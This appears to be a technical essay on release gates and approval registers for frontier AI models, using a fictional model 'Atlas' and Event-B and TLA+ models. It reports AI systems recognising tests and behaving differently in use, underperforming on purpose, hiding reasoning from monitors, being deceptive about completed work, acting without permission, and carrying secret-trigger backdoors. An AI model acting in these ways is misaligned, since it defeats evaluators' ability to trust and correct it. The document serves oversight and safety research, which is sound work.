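An unsafe model therefore has about a 40% chance of producing a clean report, even if nobody cheats. The team might rerun the evaluation once because a server failed, again because a filter was out of date, and a third time because the grader seemed too strict. Each rerun seems reasonable on its own, but the reviewers receive only the clean report. The Atlas formula is true for that report because the formula doesn't refer to the other runs.

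So the guard has to count attempts, and the testers have to register each one before it starts, including any they later abandon. The simplest fix is to pool the results. Ten runs of 300 make 3,000 trials, and a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about 30 of them. If pooling is impractical, the developer can make each attempt harder to pass. Requiring about 530 clean trials instead of 300 cuts this model's chance of passing a single attempt to 0.5%, and its chance of passing at least one of ten attempts to about 5%.

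Counting attempts separately for each bundle would let a team reset the count by changing a comma in Atlas's system prompt, because any change creates a new bundle. The count should carry over to closely related bundles and reset only when a reviewer signs a statement that the change could plausibly have fixed the failure. Saved copies from one training run should also share a count, so a team that tests ten and submits the best has used ten attempts.

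### Fixed thresholds or a reasoned case

The Atlas guard depends entirely on a number that someone chose in advance. In a safety case, the developer must instead use whatever evidence is relevant to argue that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) supports them on the grounds that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues add in *Safety Cases* that such cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, though they leave open questions about method.

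A good case shows how its claims depend on each other, which separate thresholds tend to hide. For example, thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the claims that Apollo Research, one of four outside organisations assessing OpenAI's models, will examine: that training did not reward subversion (working covertly against the developer's intentions), that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim relies heavily on the fourth, because if subversion is undetectable, a log showing no attempts is weak evidence that there were none. If each claim had its own threshold, all four could be met without anyone noticing this dependence.

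Thresholds also miss problems that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its head of safety systems said the model had regressed by being more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done and by going ahead with tasks without asking for permission. Neither fault is a cyber or biological capability, so a guard that checked only thresholds for those capabilities would not have stopped the release.

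The best argument for fixed thresholds is that people find it hard to judge their own work honestly before a launch. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* covers the departure of David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. He wrote that the company wasn't taking enough care as it moved from one launch to the next. Under pressure to launch, a clever team can write a persuasive case for almost any model. A threshold the company set six months earlier is much harder to explain away, and outsiders can see when the company breaks its own rule.

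Long (2026) argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety cases also have a more basic problem, because it is unclear how to apply the methods of safety engineering to advanced AI, or whether they work for it. He explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and specifying its operating conditions, and that they usually focus on harm from intended use rather than from attackers. The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the difficulty of drawing a boundary, since another company's database would probably not have appeared in a case about OpenAI's test environment. thezvi supports OpenAI's guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

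Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published sketches of safety cases. Its ideal is a case that puts a bound on the probability of catastrophe, which would combine the two approaches but is a long way off. The 1% bound for Atlas covers one type of request in one test, and deriving a probability of catastrophe from it would require many untested assumptions.

It is better for a release gate to require both passing the thresholds and an adequate safety case. The thresholds set a minimum, and the safety case must address everything they leave out. A bundle that fails either requirement is not released, however well it does on the other. If the company believes that a threshold is wrong, it should change the threshold openly through a separate procedure, not argue around it in the safety case for a particular model.

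### When the guard is true and the model is unsafe

Atlas could be dangerous even if every clause of the Atlas guard is true. The testers may have chosen the wrong requests, the head of safety may have made a mistake, or Atlas may belong to the unlucky 5%.

A harder problem is that the model may recognise the test. Engadget reports that Robinson worries the latest models may understand when someone is testing their alignment, aim for a good score, and then behave completely differently in real use. OpenAI includes such abilities in its tiers for loss of control, most of which it describes as exploratory. A Tier 1 model can recognise an evaluation if prompted and may subtly underperform when told to. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods. A Tier 2 finding for loss of control should therefore also cast doubt on a model's low cyber scores.

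Suppose Atlas recognises 270 of the 300 requests as tests and refuses them for that reason. Only the other 30 are evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, so the bound on its failure rate in real use rises from 1% to about 9.5%. If it recognises all 300, the clean result gives no bound.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested and setting "blocking thresholds" for this. In the Atlas guard, such a threshold would be another clause, true only if the recognition rate has been measured and is below a set level.

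Testers often use a model's written reasoning to measure the rate at which it suspects a test, but the model might suspect one without writing this down. OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see the reasoning during training, because a model rewarded for its reasoning could learn to hide what the monitors are looking for. Following this advice makes the measured rate more trustworthy, but a low rate could still mean that the model has stopped mentioning its suspicions.

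Evidence from internal use can help, because staff give the model real work, which it is less likely to classify as a test. A guard on public release could require several weeks of such use with monitoring on. The model may still behave differently with customers, particularly if it can detect from the system prompt or its tools that it is being used internally.

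## Deciding when a fine-tuned model needs a new review

Once staff start using Atlas, they will find faults, which the developer will often fix by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning creates a new version, which starts as a candidate with no approvals. A process that copies the parent's approvals to the new version can let untested weights reach the public, an error that a model checker can find. But a full review takes time, and the new version may be almost identical to its parent. The developer therefore needs a rule for when a new version can inherit an approval.

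### Three possible rules

The strictest rule is that every fine-tuned version needs its own full review. If a review takes ten working days and the developer makes 200 fine-tuned versions a year, the reviews take 2,000 working days, or about nine people's full-time work. The rule can also make users less safe, because a faulty version may stay in service while the repaired one waits for review. Overworked reviewers may also start approving versions without reading much.

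Letting a version inherit approval when the change is small, such as a run with fewer than 1,000 training examples or a test score that moves by less than 5%, takes less work than reviewing every version. Software can check these limits in seconds. The rule fails if many small changes add up, or if one small change has a large effect.

The developer can also approve a whole class of changes in advance, such as "fine-tunes of this exact version on customer-service transcripts, with our filters left on". Reviewers do most of the work once, by testing many examples of the class. But if they misjudge the class, the error applies to every version in it, including versions nobody has made yet.

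### Ten changes of 4%

Suppose a new version of Atlas inherits its parent's approval if its score on a test of hacking skill is at most 5% above the parent's. The reviewed version scores 50. Ten fine-tunes in a row each raise the score by 4%, so all ten pass. The last version scores:

50 × 1.04¹⁰ ≈ 74

That is about 48% higher than in the version people reviewed. A lower limit only delays the problem, since 40 steps of 1% compound to roughly the same increase.

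The guard should instead compare each new version v with its last reviewed ancestor a:

score(v) ≤ 1.05 × score(a)

The limit is now 52.5. The first fine-tune scores 52 and passes, while the second scores 54.1 and needs a review. The register must record which version is a, and only a full review may change that entry. If passing the 5% check counted as a review, a would be updated to each version that passed, and the tenth version would pass again.

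Some limits apply to the training run, such as those on compute or the number of examples. For these, the software has to add up the amounts used in all runs since the last full review.

The test also has to be precise enough for the limit. If it has 100 independent tasks and Atlas solves half of them, the score has a standard error of 5 points, twice the 2.5-point rise the limit allows, so which versions inherit would depend largely on chance. Each version would need to attempt about 3,000 tasks for a 2.5-point difference between two versions to exceed the usual 95% margin of error.

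Comparing a version only with its predecessor is a natural choice when the aim is to improve a model. *SoftModel* (Xie, 2026) describes a small model that keeps learning while in service. A changed version replaces the current one only if it scores strictly higher on the newest part of a stream of labelled data that is kept out of training. This prevents any single step from making the model worse on that data, but the tenth version could still be worse than the first at tasks that no longer appear in the stream. Such a gate would also be dangerous if the score measured an ability like hacking, because each new version would have to score higher than the last.

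### Small fine-tunes with large effects

Comparing a model with the right ancestor helps only if the guard measures something that tracks behaviour. Compute and the number of training examples are easy to measure, but neither reliably tracks behaviour, because a small run on one subject can change how a model behaves on many others. When narrow training makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks, researchers call it *emergent misalignment*.

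*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) credits Betley and colleagues with showing that training on insecure code or risky data can have this effect, and reproduces it by fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an openly released Meta model, on risky financial data. The researchers also tried to repair the damage with StTP and StMP, two variants of a technique that steers the model towards honesty by adjusting its internal activity while it writes.

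| Version of Llama-3.3-70B | Misaligned answers | Mean alignment score | Score on MASK, an honesty test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| After fine-tuning on risky financial data | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| After fine-tuning, with StTP steering | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| After fine-tuning, with StMP steering | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

A guard that measured only honesty would have detected a ten-point fall, while misaligned answers rose from none to two in five. It would also have passed both repaired versions, which score higher on honesty than the original even though at least a fifth of their answers are still misaligned. So a version that has been repaired after failing one test needs to be retested on the others too. Llama-3.3-70B is much weaker than the frontier models of 2026, and the size of the effect could be quite different in those models.

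Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage also varies across evaluation questions, so a short test could easily miss it. They tried several learning schedules for one narrow fine-tune, looking for one that would teach the task equally well and do less harm elsewhere, but found no strong examples. This suggests that a developer can't rely on an approved training recipe to prevent the problem.

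More encouragingly, the model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could help predict its alignment scores on them afterwards. If this result is confirmed, testers could concentrate on the questions the model is most likely to answer badly. Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning shifted internal activity in fairly similar ways on the training prompts and the test questions. The size of that shift might eventually be a better measure of change than compute, but researchers would first have to show which shifts are harmless.

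*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which studied models such as Llama and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, found that fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used datasets can reduce a model's safety even when the user means no harm, though less than malicious training does. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is therefore not enough to preserve the model's safety.

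A size limit is still useful in one direction. A large change should always trigger a full review, but a small one shouldn't excuse a version from testing. Every new version should take an automated set of behavioural tests, including questions unrelated to its training data. It should inherit approval only if, for each test k:

|scoreₖ(v) − scoreₖ(a)| ≤ limitₖ

Averaging over all the tests would be worse, because a gain in honesty could cancel out a loss elsewhere. Taking the absolute value means that unexpected improvements also trigger a review. This is sensible for hacking skill, and it has little downside for refusals, since somebody should understand why a model suddenly refuses far more requests.

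### What current rules use as a trigger

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on the legal duties of a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked*). In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

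This threshold is far above the size of an ordinary fine-tune. Suppose Atlas learned from 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) and a customer fine-tunes it on 5 million. If each token takes about the same compute, the fine-tune uses 0.00005% of the original compute, and reaching a third would take about 670,000 such runs. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog from the law firm DLA Piper, says few current modifications should meet the threshold. It also mentions institutions whose fine-tuning quickly and materially changed what a model could do, even with fairly small datasets.

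Compute has the advantage that a company can estimate it before training starts, without arguing about test results. But the criterion is meant for allocating legal duties, which is different from deciding whether a version is safe to release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a new provider's duties on documentation, training data and copyright cover only its own modification. If the model has systemic risk, the modifier must meet all the systemic-risk duties and notify the Commission. It seems reasonable to spare a small company that work, but a developer who used the same threshold in a release gate would let nearly every fine-tune through without a new review.

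The one-third criterion doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that later development by the original provider, including fine-tuning, remains part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The register should still treat each result as a new version, because the legal category doesn't show whether anyone tested the new weights. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI, as an original provider, must also revise its model reports if training after the initial run changes a model's capabilities, or if new integrations increase its risk.

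Anthropic's trigger is based on capability and risk. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months, not for each release. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. If it finds that an internal model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of the models already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that finding.

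Anthropic therefore compares new models with models it has already analysed, which is close to the ancestor rule for Atlas. As long as the comparison point stays fixed, ten small updates can't add up to a large change unnoticed. But an analysis in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, also counts, so a series of brief analyses could move the point forward. Anthropic has used a fixed point before. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities (Anthropic, 2026). The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", and the 30-day rule only requires publication, so a model can already be in internal use when the analysis appears.

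OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, if no existing safeguards report addresses the associated risks. Examples include significant changes to how people can use a model, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

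A footnote in the framework comes close to a rule of inheritance. If OpenAI has found a model to be below the "High" threshold, versions it fine-tunes from that model ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. The same applies to distilled versions, which learn from the model's outputs, and quantised ones, which store its weights less precisely. The exemption saves a lot of work on weak models, but it has two gaps. The developer may have no reason to suspect a gain until it runs the tests it is allowed to skip. Emergent misalignment also needn't involve any gain in capability, so a version like the fine-tuned Llama could inherit the exemption.

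OpenAI may soon change these triggers. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026, after its finding about Astra. The footnote would not cover fine-tunes of Astra anyway, because it applies only to models OpenAI has found to be below "High".

Google DeepMind organises its Frontier Safety Framework around "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. METR counts version 3.0 of that framework among nine policies that address the timing or frequency of evaluations. A capability level can show that a fine-tuned model needs stronger safeguards, but developers still need a schedule or some other trigger for testing the model.

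### Who can refuse a fine-tuned version

When the developer does its own fine-tuning, it controls the data, the training run, the weights and the serving software. It can compare the new version with any ancestor it has kept, and refuse to serve it until the guard is true. It should also check that its safeguards still suit the new version. OpenAI evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and notes that a model is easier to monitor if an intention to cheat appears in its reasoning. Fine-tuning a model to reason more briefly could make the same monitor less effective.

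Many customers fine-tune a model through an interface, supplying the training examples while the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. The developer can therefore refuse a job before training starts and refuse to serve the resulting model. The second check matters more, because harmless-looking data can still weaken safeguards. According to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, a customer's fine-tuning may undo even impeccable alignment in the original model. The developer therefore can't approve a fine-tuned version solely because it approved the original.

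Once a model's weights are openly released, anyone with a copy can fine-tune it on their own computers, and the original developer can't stop them. Hosting services and companies that build products on the weights can apply their own guards, but someone who wants to remove the safeguards will avoid both. The developer's last useful guard is on the release of the weights, which it can't reverse, so the review before release has to consider the versions other people could make. OpenAI's framework suggests that testers fine-tune the model if the company plans to release its weights. For Atlas, testers could try to remove its safeguards with a realistic budget and then measure how much the result helps an attacker. The original version's refusals would be very weak evidence of safety, since a user could train them away.

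### Approving customers' versions by class

A developer with 5,000 customer versions can't give each one a ten-day review. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together in its Risk Reports and to justify each grouping. A developer can group customers' fine-tunes in a similar way. The table shows a possible class approval for Atlas, with invented numbers.

| Part | Condition for a customer's version |
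|---|---|
| Parent | The reviewed Atlas bundle, identified by its digest; no fine-tunes of other fine-tunes |
| Training | The interface's standard method, with at most 10,000 examples in total |
| Data | The automated filter has checked every example |
| Safeguards and tools | The same filters, monitoring and tool permissions as the parent |
| Safety test | At most 12 harmful answers to 2,000 harmful requests |
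| Behaviour test | Scores on unrelated questions within the set limits of the parent's |
| Expiry | 90 days, or as soon as the parent loses its approval |

Each version still needs its own approval record. When a version meets every condition, the software can sign a record that names its exact bundle and the class approval it relies on. An auditor can then trace a customer's version to the people who approved the class. A version that fails any condition remains a candidate and goes to a human reviewer.

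The safety test allows a few failures because a stricter-looking test would create a lot of unnecessary work. Suppose all 5,000 versions give harmful answers to only 0.1% of harmful requests. If the test were 300 requests with no failures allowed, the chance that a version fails it would be:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

About 1,300 versions would then go to human reviewers. With a test of 2,000 requests that allows up to 12 failures, nearly all of them pass. A version with a 1% failure rate has about a 4% chance of passing, compared with about 5% on the shorter test. Testing all 5,000 versions takes 10 million requests, which software can send and grade.

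People should also inspect a random sample in depth, since the automated tests may all miss the same problem. If they examine 300 of the 5,000 versions and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the versions, or 50, are faulty. This estimate is of limited use against a malicious customer, who could train a version to behave badly only after a secret phrase that neither the automated tests nor the inspectors are likely to try. Customers who want riskier uses, such as security testing, should therefore have their own class with identity checks and closer monitoring.

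Once one customer finds a dataset that passes the filter but weakens the safeguards, others can copy it. The state machine therefore needs an event that suspends every version relying on the class approval, and the register has to record which versions those are.

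## A worked model and how to check it

The rules for inheriting approval all depend on the register tying each approval to one exact version. A machine with four variables and four events is enough to show what goes wrong when it doesn't, and is small enough to check by hand.

### A single approval flag

Suppose the developer of Atlas numbers its versions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each number stands for a whole release bundle. The first design for the register has these variables:

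- v is the current version, the one the team is working on.
- P is the set of versions that have passed evaluation.
- a is a flag for approval, either yes or no.
- s is the version that the public servers run, or "none".

At the start, v is 1, P is empty, a is "no" and s is "none".

| Event | Guard | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | None | P := P ∪ {v} |
| Approve | v ∈ P | a := yes |
| Fine-tune | None | v := v + 1 |
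| Release | a = yes | s := v |

The sign := gives a variable a new value, and variables that don't appear in an event stay the same. "Evaluate" stands for an evaluation that the version passes. A failed evaluation would change nothing here, so the model has no event for it.

The design looks reasonable, since approval requires a passed evaluation and release requires approval. The public should never get an unevaluated version, so the invariant is s = none ∨ s ∈ P. But four allowed events make it false:

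| Step | Event | v | P | a | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 1 | ∅ | no | none |
| 1 | Evaluate | 1 | {1} | no | none |
| 2 | Approve | 1 | {1} | yes | none |
| 3 | Fine-tune | 2 | {1} | yes | none |
| 4 | Release | 2 | {1} | yes | 2 |

Version 2 is now public, although nobody has evaluated it. The rules are wrong, because the flag records only that somebody approved a version, and the fine-tune has since replaced that version. Every guard was true when its event happened, so this isn't a silent skip, and an auditor who compared the log with the rules would find no violation.

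### Approval that belongs to a version

The repair replaces the flag with A, the set of approved versions. Here is the whole machine in the style of Event-B:

```
variables    v, P, A, s

invariants   A ⊆ P
             s = none ∨ s ∈ A

start        v := 1    P := ∅    A := ∅    s := none

evaluate     begin              P := P ∪ {v}    end
approve      when v ∈ P  then   A := A ∪ {v}    end
fine-tune    begin              v := v + 1      end
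release      when v ∈ A  then   s := v          end
```

(A complete Event-B file would also declare the type of each variable.)

After the evaluate, approve and fine-tune steps, A is {1} and v is 2. The guard on release stays false until version 2 is itself evaluated and approved.

A simpler repair is to keep the flag and have the fine-tune event reset it to "no". This works for these four events. But if someone later adds another event that changes v, such as loading an older set of weights, that event must reset the flag too, which is easy to forget. The flag also can't show which earlier versions had approval, information that a rollback event would need. With the set A, a new event that changes v needs no extra clause.

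### The proof, event by event

To show that the two invariants always hold, one checks the starting state and then each event separately. *Managing LTL properties in Event-B refinement* calls this the key proof obligation, and for an event with guard G it looks like this:

I(x) ∧ G(x) ∧ BA(x, x′) ⟹ I(x′)

Here x stands for the values of all the variables before the event, x′ for their values afterwards, I for the invariants and BA for the "before-after" formula that describes the event's effect. *Event-based Formalization of Safety-critical Operating System Standards* (2015) describes Rodin, a tool that generates these obligations automatically and helps to prove them. The repaired machine's obligations are short enough to prove by hand.

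| Event | Why A ⊆ P still holds | Why s = none ∨ s ∈ A still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Both sets are empty | s is "none" |
| Evaluate | P can only grow | s and A stay the same |
| Approve | The only possible new member of A is v, and the guard requires v ∈ P | A can only grow |
| Fine-tune | A and P stay the same | s and A stay the same |
| Release | A and P stay the same | s becomes v, and the guard requires v ∈ A |

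Together, the invariants give the result the developer wanted. Any version the servers run is in A, and everything in A is also in P, so that version has passed evaluation. This holds for any number of versions.

The proof also helps when the design changes. Suppose the developer adds an event that removes a version from P when its test results expire. To keep A ⊆ P true, the event must also remove that version from A. If the version is already in public release, this raises the same question as revoking its approval.

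Real guards have many more conditions than v ∈ P. A designer can add them by refinement, which requires each detailed guard to be at least as strong as the simple one it replaces. For example, a designer can replace v ∈ A with a guard that also requires two signatures and an unexpired test, but not with "v ∈ A, or v is a minor update", because that can be true when v ∈ A is false.

### Why "s ∈ P" alone is not enough

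The property the developer cares about, s = none ∨ s ∈ P, is true in every state the repaired machine can reach, but the event-by-event method can't prove it if we leave out A ⊆ P.

The difficulty is the release event. Its guard gives v ∈ A, while the proof needs v ∈ P, and nothing in the assumption connects the two sets. Consider this state:

v = 1, P = ∅, A = {1}, s = none

The statement is true in this state because the servers run nothing. But version 1 has approval, so it can be released, and the servers would then run an unevaluated version. The machine can never reach this state, because nobody can approve version 1 before it passes. That fact must still be included as an assumption, written A ⊆ P.

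An invariant strong enough to be proved this way is called an *inductive invariant*. Finding one is often the hardest part of a proof. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Etcd, a widely used distributed system whose servers elect a leader. Proving that no two servers lead in the same term requires also proving that every leader has votes from a quorum and that each voter supports at most one candidate per term. Any two quorums share a voter, so two leaders in one term would have to be the same server.

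With two versions, software can test whether an invariant is inductive by trying each event once from every state that satisfies it, including unreachable states. The pair of invariants is true in 30 states, and no event leads out of them. The weaker statement is true in 64 states, but a release makes it false in 12 of those.

### Nineteen states

The other way to check the machine is to let a computer visit every state it can reach. This is *model checking*. Here is the repaired machine in TLA+, for the model checker TLC:

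```
---- MODULE ReleaseGate ----
EXTENDS Naturals
CONSTANT N
VARIABLES v, P, A, s

Init     == v = 1 /\ P = {} /\ A = {} /\ s = 0
Evaluate == P' = P \cup {v} /\ UNCHANGED <<v, A, s>>
Approve  == v \in P /\ A' = A \cup {v} /\ UNCHANGED <<v, P, s>>
FineTune == v < N /\ v' = v + 1 /\ UNCHANGED <<P, A, s>>
Release  == v \in A /\ s' = v /\ UNCHANGED <<v, P, A>>

Next     == Evaluate \/ Approve \/ FineTune \/ Release
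Spec     == Init /\ [][Next]_<<v, P, A, s>>
Inv      == A \subseteq P /\ (s = 0 \/ s \in A)
====
```

The symbols /\ and \/ mean "and" and "or", and s = 0 stands for "none". The main difference from the Event-B version is the constant N, the largest version number. TLC needs this limit because it can't visit infinitely many states. A separate configuration file sets N and lists Inv as the invariant to check.

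For N = 2, the machine has 19 reachable states. In the table, "not approved" covers two cases, a version that has passed evaluation and one that hasn't.

| Current version | Version 1 | Version 2 | Possible values of s | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not approved | Does not exist yet | none | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| 1 | Approved | Does not exist yet | none, 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Not approved | Not approved | none | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 |
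| 2 | Approved | Not approved | none, 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| 2 | Not approved | Approved | none, 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| 2 | Approved | Approved | none, 1, 2 | 3 |

The total is 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 19. The types alone would allow 96 combinations (two values of v, four of P, four of A and three of s), so most never occur.

It's worth working out the number of distinct states by hand before running TLC, at least for a machine this small. If TLC reports a different number, either the model or the designer's understanding of it is wrong, even if no invariant fails.

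### What a bounded check leaves open

A model checker is usually better to start with. It needs no clever invariant, and when something is wrong it produces a counterexample that anybody in the company can follow. But it only covers the sizes it is run on.

The flag design shows how this can mislead. With N = 1, it has four reachable states and the invariant is true in all of them, because the error occurs only with two or more versions. A developer who tested the design with one version to save time would find no error in a machine that can release untested models.

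Experts make the same mistake. Cheng and colleagues report that a TLA+ specification of transactions in MongoDB, a database, wrongly allowed one transaction to use two routers with different read timestamps. Model checking had missed this because the configuration it used had only one router. While preparing their benchmark, they found 46 problems in specifications, most of which had already been model-checked extensively.

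Raising N helps, but the number of states grows quickly. When the current version is k, each of the k versions may be unevaluated, evaluated or approved, and s is either "none" or one of the approved versions. That gives 3ᵏ + k·3ᵏ⁻¹ states for each k, and the total is the sum from k = 1 to N.

| N | Reachable states |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 73 |
| 5 | 910 |
| 10 | 369,055 |
| 20 | About 39 billion |

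A state machine covering a year in which a developer makes 200 fine-tuned versions would need about 3 × 10⁹⁷ states. No computer could visit them one by one, but the five-row proof covers them all.

Most design errors in a machine like this should show up in a check with only two or three versions, because they involve confusing one version with another. This is a reason to trust a small check, but it doesn't guarantee that the design is correct. It makes sense to run TLC until it stops finding errors, then prove the most important invariants.

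Neither method covers what the model leaves out, such as a weak evaluation or an engineer who bypasses the enforcement point.

### When checking and loading are separate steps

The model also assumes that each event happens all at once. *Event-based Formalization of Safety-critical Operating System Standards* describes this as a basic rule of Event-B, in which an event takes no time and two events can't happen simultaneously. In the repaired machine, release therefore checks the guard and changes the servers in a single step.

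A real release script probably does this in two steps. It asks the register whether the current version has approval, and a few minutes later it loads the current weights. To model this, one can replace release with two events and a flag called "ok", which starts as "no":

| Event | Guard | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Check | v ∈ A | ok := yes |
| Load | ok = yes | s := v |

The original error recurs, with a five-step counterexample: evaluate, approve, check, fine-tune, load. If a fine-tuning job finishes between the check and the load, the servers get a version that nobody has approved.

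The repair is also the same. The check should store the version it examined, and the load should use that stored version even if the current version has since changed. If r is the stored version, check sets r := v, load sets s := r, and the proof needs one more invariant, r = none ∨ r ∈ A. In a real system, r should be the digest of the release bundle, not a name like "latest" that can later point to a different bundle.

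This error would be hard to find by reading the policy, because the script does check for approval before release, and the policy would describe only that check.

### "Eventually reviewed" allows review afterwards

A correct proof of the wrong requirement is no help. Suppose a policy promises that every release eventually gets a review, and an engineer turns this into a formula:

□(release ⇒ ◇review)

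The box means "always" and the diamond means "eventually", so the formula requires a review at the moment of each release or later. This is a liveness property with no deadline, so a developer that releases a model on Monday and reviews it on Friday satisfies it.

What the policy presumably means is that the review comes before the release. For each version w, this is:

(¬release(w)) W review(w)

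The W stands for "weak until", which means version w stays unreleased until it is reviewed, or forever if it never is. This is a safety property. In the repaired machine, the invariant s = none ∨ s ∈ A captures the same idea, with approval in place of review.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, published a formula of the first kind. Their system guides a language model through consultations in traditional Chinese medicine, using a state machine with nine states. One of its rules is:

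□(PRESCRIBE ⇒ ◇(REVIEW ∨ ABORTED))

They call this a "safety invariant", but under Alpern and Schneider's definitions it is a liveness property. If a log stops just after PRESCRIBE, the review could still happen later.

The formula fits their design, in which the review state comes after the prescribing state, and separate checks for dangerous combinations and doses run before any prescription goes out. But if a developer copied the formula for a release gate, it would permit a release with no prior review. The "aborted" option would make this worse, because the developer could release a model, withdraw it a week later and satisfy the formula without ever reviewing the model.

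Their other formula, a safety property, is closer to what a release gate needs. It keeps the consultation in its information-gathering state while the information is less than 60% complete, unless the system forces a move, for example after a timeout or too many turns. That exception may be sensible in a conversation, where the alternative is to keep asking the patient questions. In a release gate, it would let a model through after a long enough wait, even if the information was incomplete.

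Liu and colleagues leave model checking of these rules to future work. A model checker would probably reject the first rule unless it also assumed that the system keeps making transitions, because guards alone don't force transitions to happen. Their timeouts may justify that assumption.

### Breaking the model on purpose

If TLC finds no errors, the design may be correct, or the check may be too weak to find anything. One way to tell is to add errors deliberately. The table shows what should happen with the repaired machine and two versions of it with errors added.

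| Deliberate change | What the check should find |
|---|---|
| Approve has no guard | A ⊆ P fails after 1 step |
| Release has no guard | s = none ∨ s ∈ A fails after 1 step |
| Fine-tune copies the parent's approval to the new version | A ⊆ P fails after 3 steps |
| Check and load are separate, and load uses the current version | s = none ∨ s ∈ A fails after 5 steps |
| Approve requires v ∈ A when it should require v ∈ P | No invariant fails |

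The last change is a plausible typing mistake. It stops anyone from approving anything, so nothing is ever public and both invariants are trivially true. The only sign of trouble is that the machine has 6 reachable states instead of 19. Another way to catch the mistake is to have TLC check the claim that s is always "none", which should be false. TLC finds a three-step counterexample (evaluate, approve, release) in the correct machine and none in the broken one.

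*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) makes deliberately broken models a standing requirement. The paper is about an agent runtime, the software that runs an AI agent and controls its access to tools. Before the agent can act, a "control ring" has to allow the action and issue a single-use token for it. Soni built a small model of this system, checked three invariants across all 291 reachable states, and built a broken version of the model for each invariant.

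| Invariant | Broken version | Shortest counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| No action happens without a valid token for it | An action can bypass the ring | 4 steps |
| An agent does nothing after its supervisor pauses or stops it | An agent can escape this control | 8 steps |
| Each token works only once | An agent can reuse a token | 5 steps |

The tests run automatically whenever the code changes, and they fail if the checker misses any of these errors. Adding such tests to a release machine takes little work, and a developer could do it immediately. Someone reviewing a design by hand might well think of a four-step bypass, but is much more likely to miss an error that takes eight steps.

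Each of Soni's "release gates" is a set of tests that a new capability of the runtime must pass before it ships. These gates differ from the ones in a model register, so the paper is not evidence about releasing frontier models. Soni is the only author and tested his own software. He calls the results "self-graded", and an external challenge and a trial in production were unfinished. He reports that the core invariants survived six further releases unchanged, which is encouraging. However, he attributes the 291 states to a family of six invariants in the results table, but describes exhaustive checks of only three in the text.

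In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) similarly tested a system for controlling coding agents, injecting violations to see whether each control would block or detect them. Each control did, but whether the system helps developers in practice remains untested.

### Replaying real events

Broken models can show whether the checker catches errors, but not whether the model matches the real system. Developers usually test that with *trace replay*, in which they feed the model a record of what happened, one event at a time. If the model doesn't allow one of the events, either the model is out of date or somebody broke the rules.

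Suppose the log for Atlas contains four entries: evaluate version 1, approve version 1, fine-tune to version 2, release version 2. The repaired machine rejects the last entry because version 2 is not in A. The flag design would accept all four, so replay can catch only the errors that the model rules out.

Soni replayed a million synthetic traces that he had constructed to be legal, and the model rejected none of them. It did reject a trace that he had built to bypass the ring. These results show that the model accepts the behaviour he had in mind, but not that it matches a system in daily use, where people do things that nobody anticipated.

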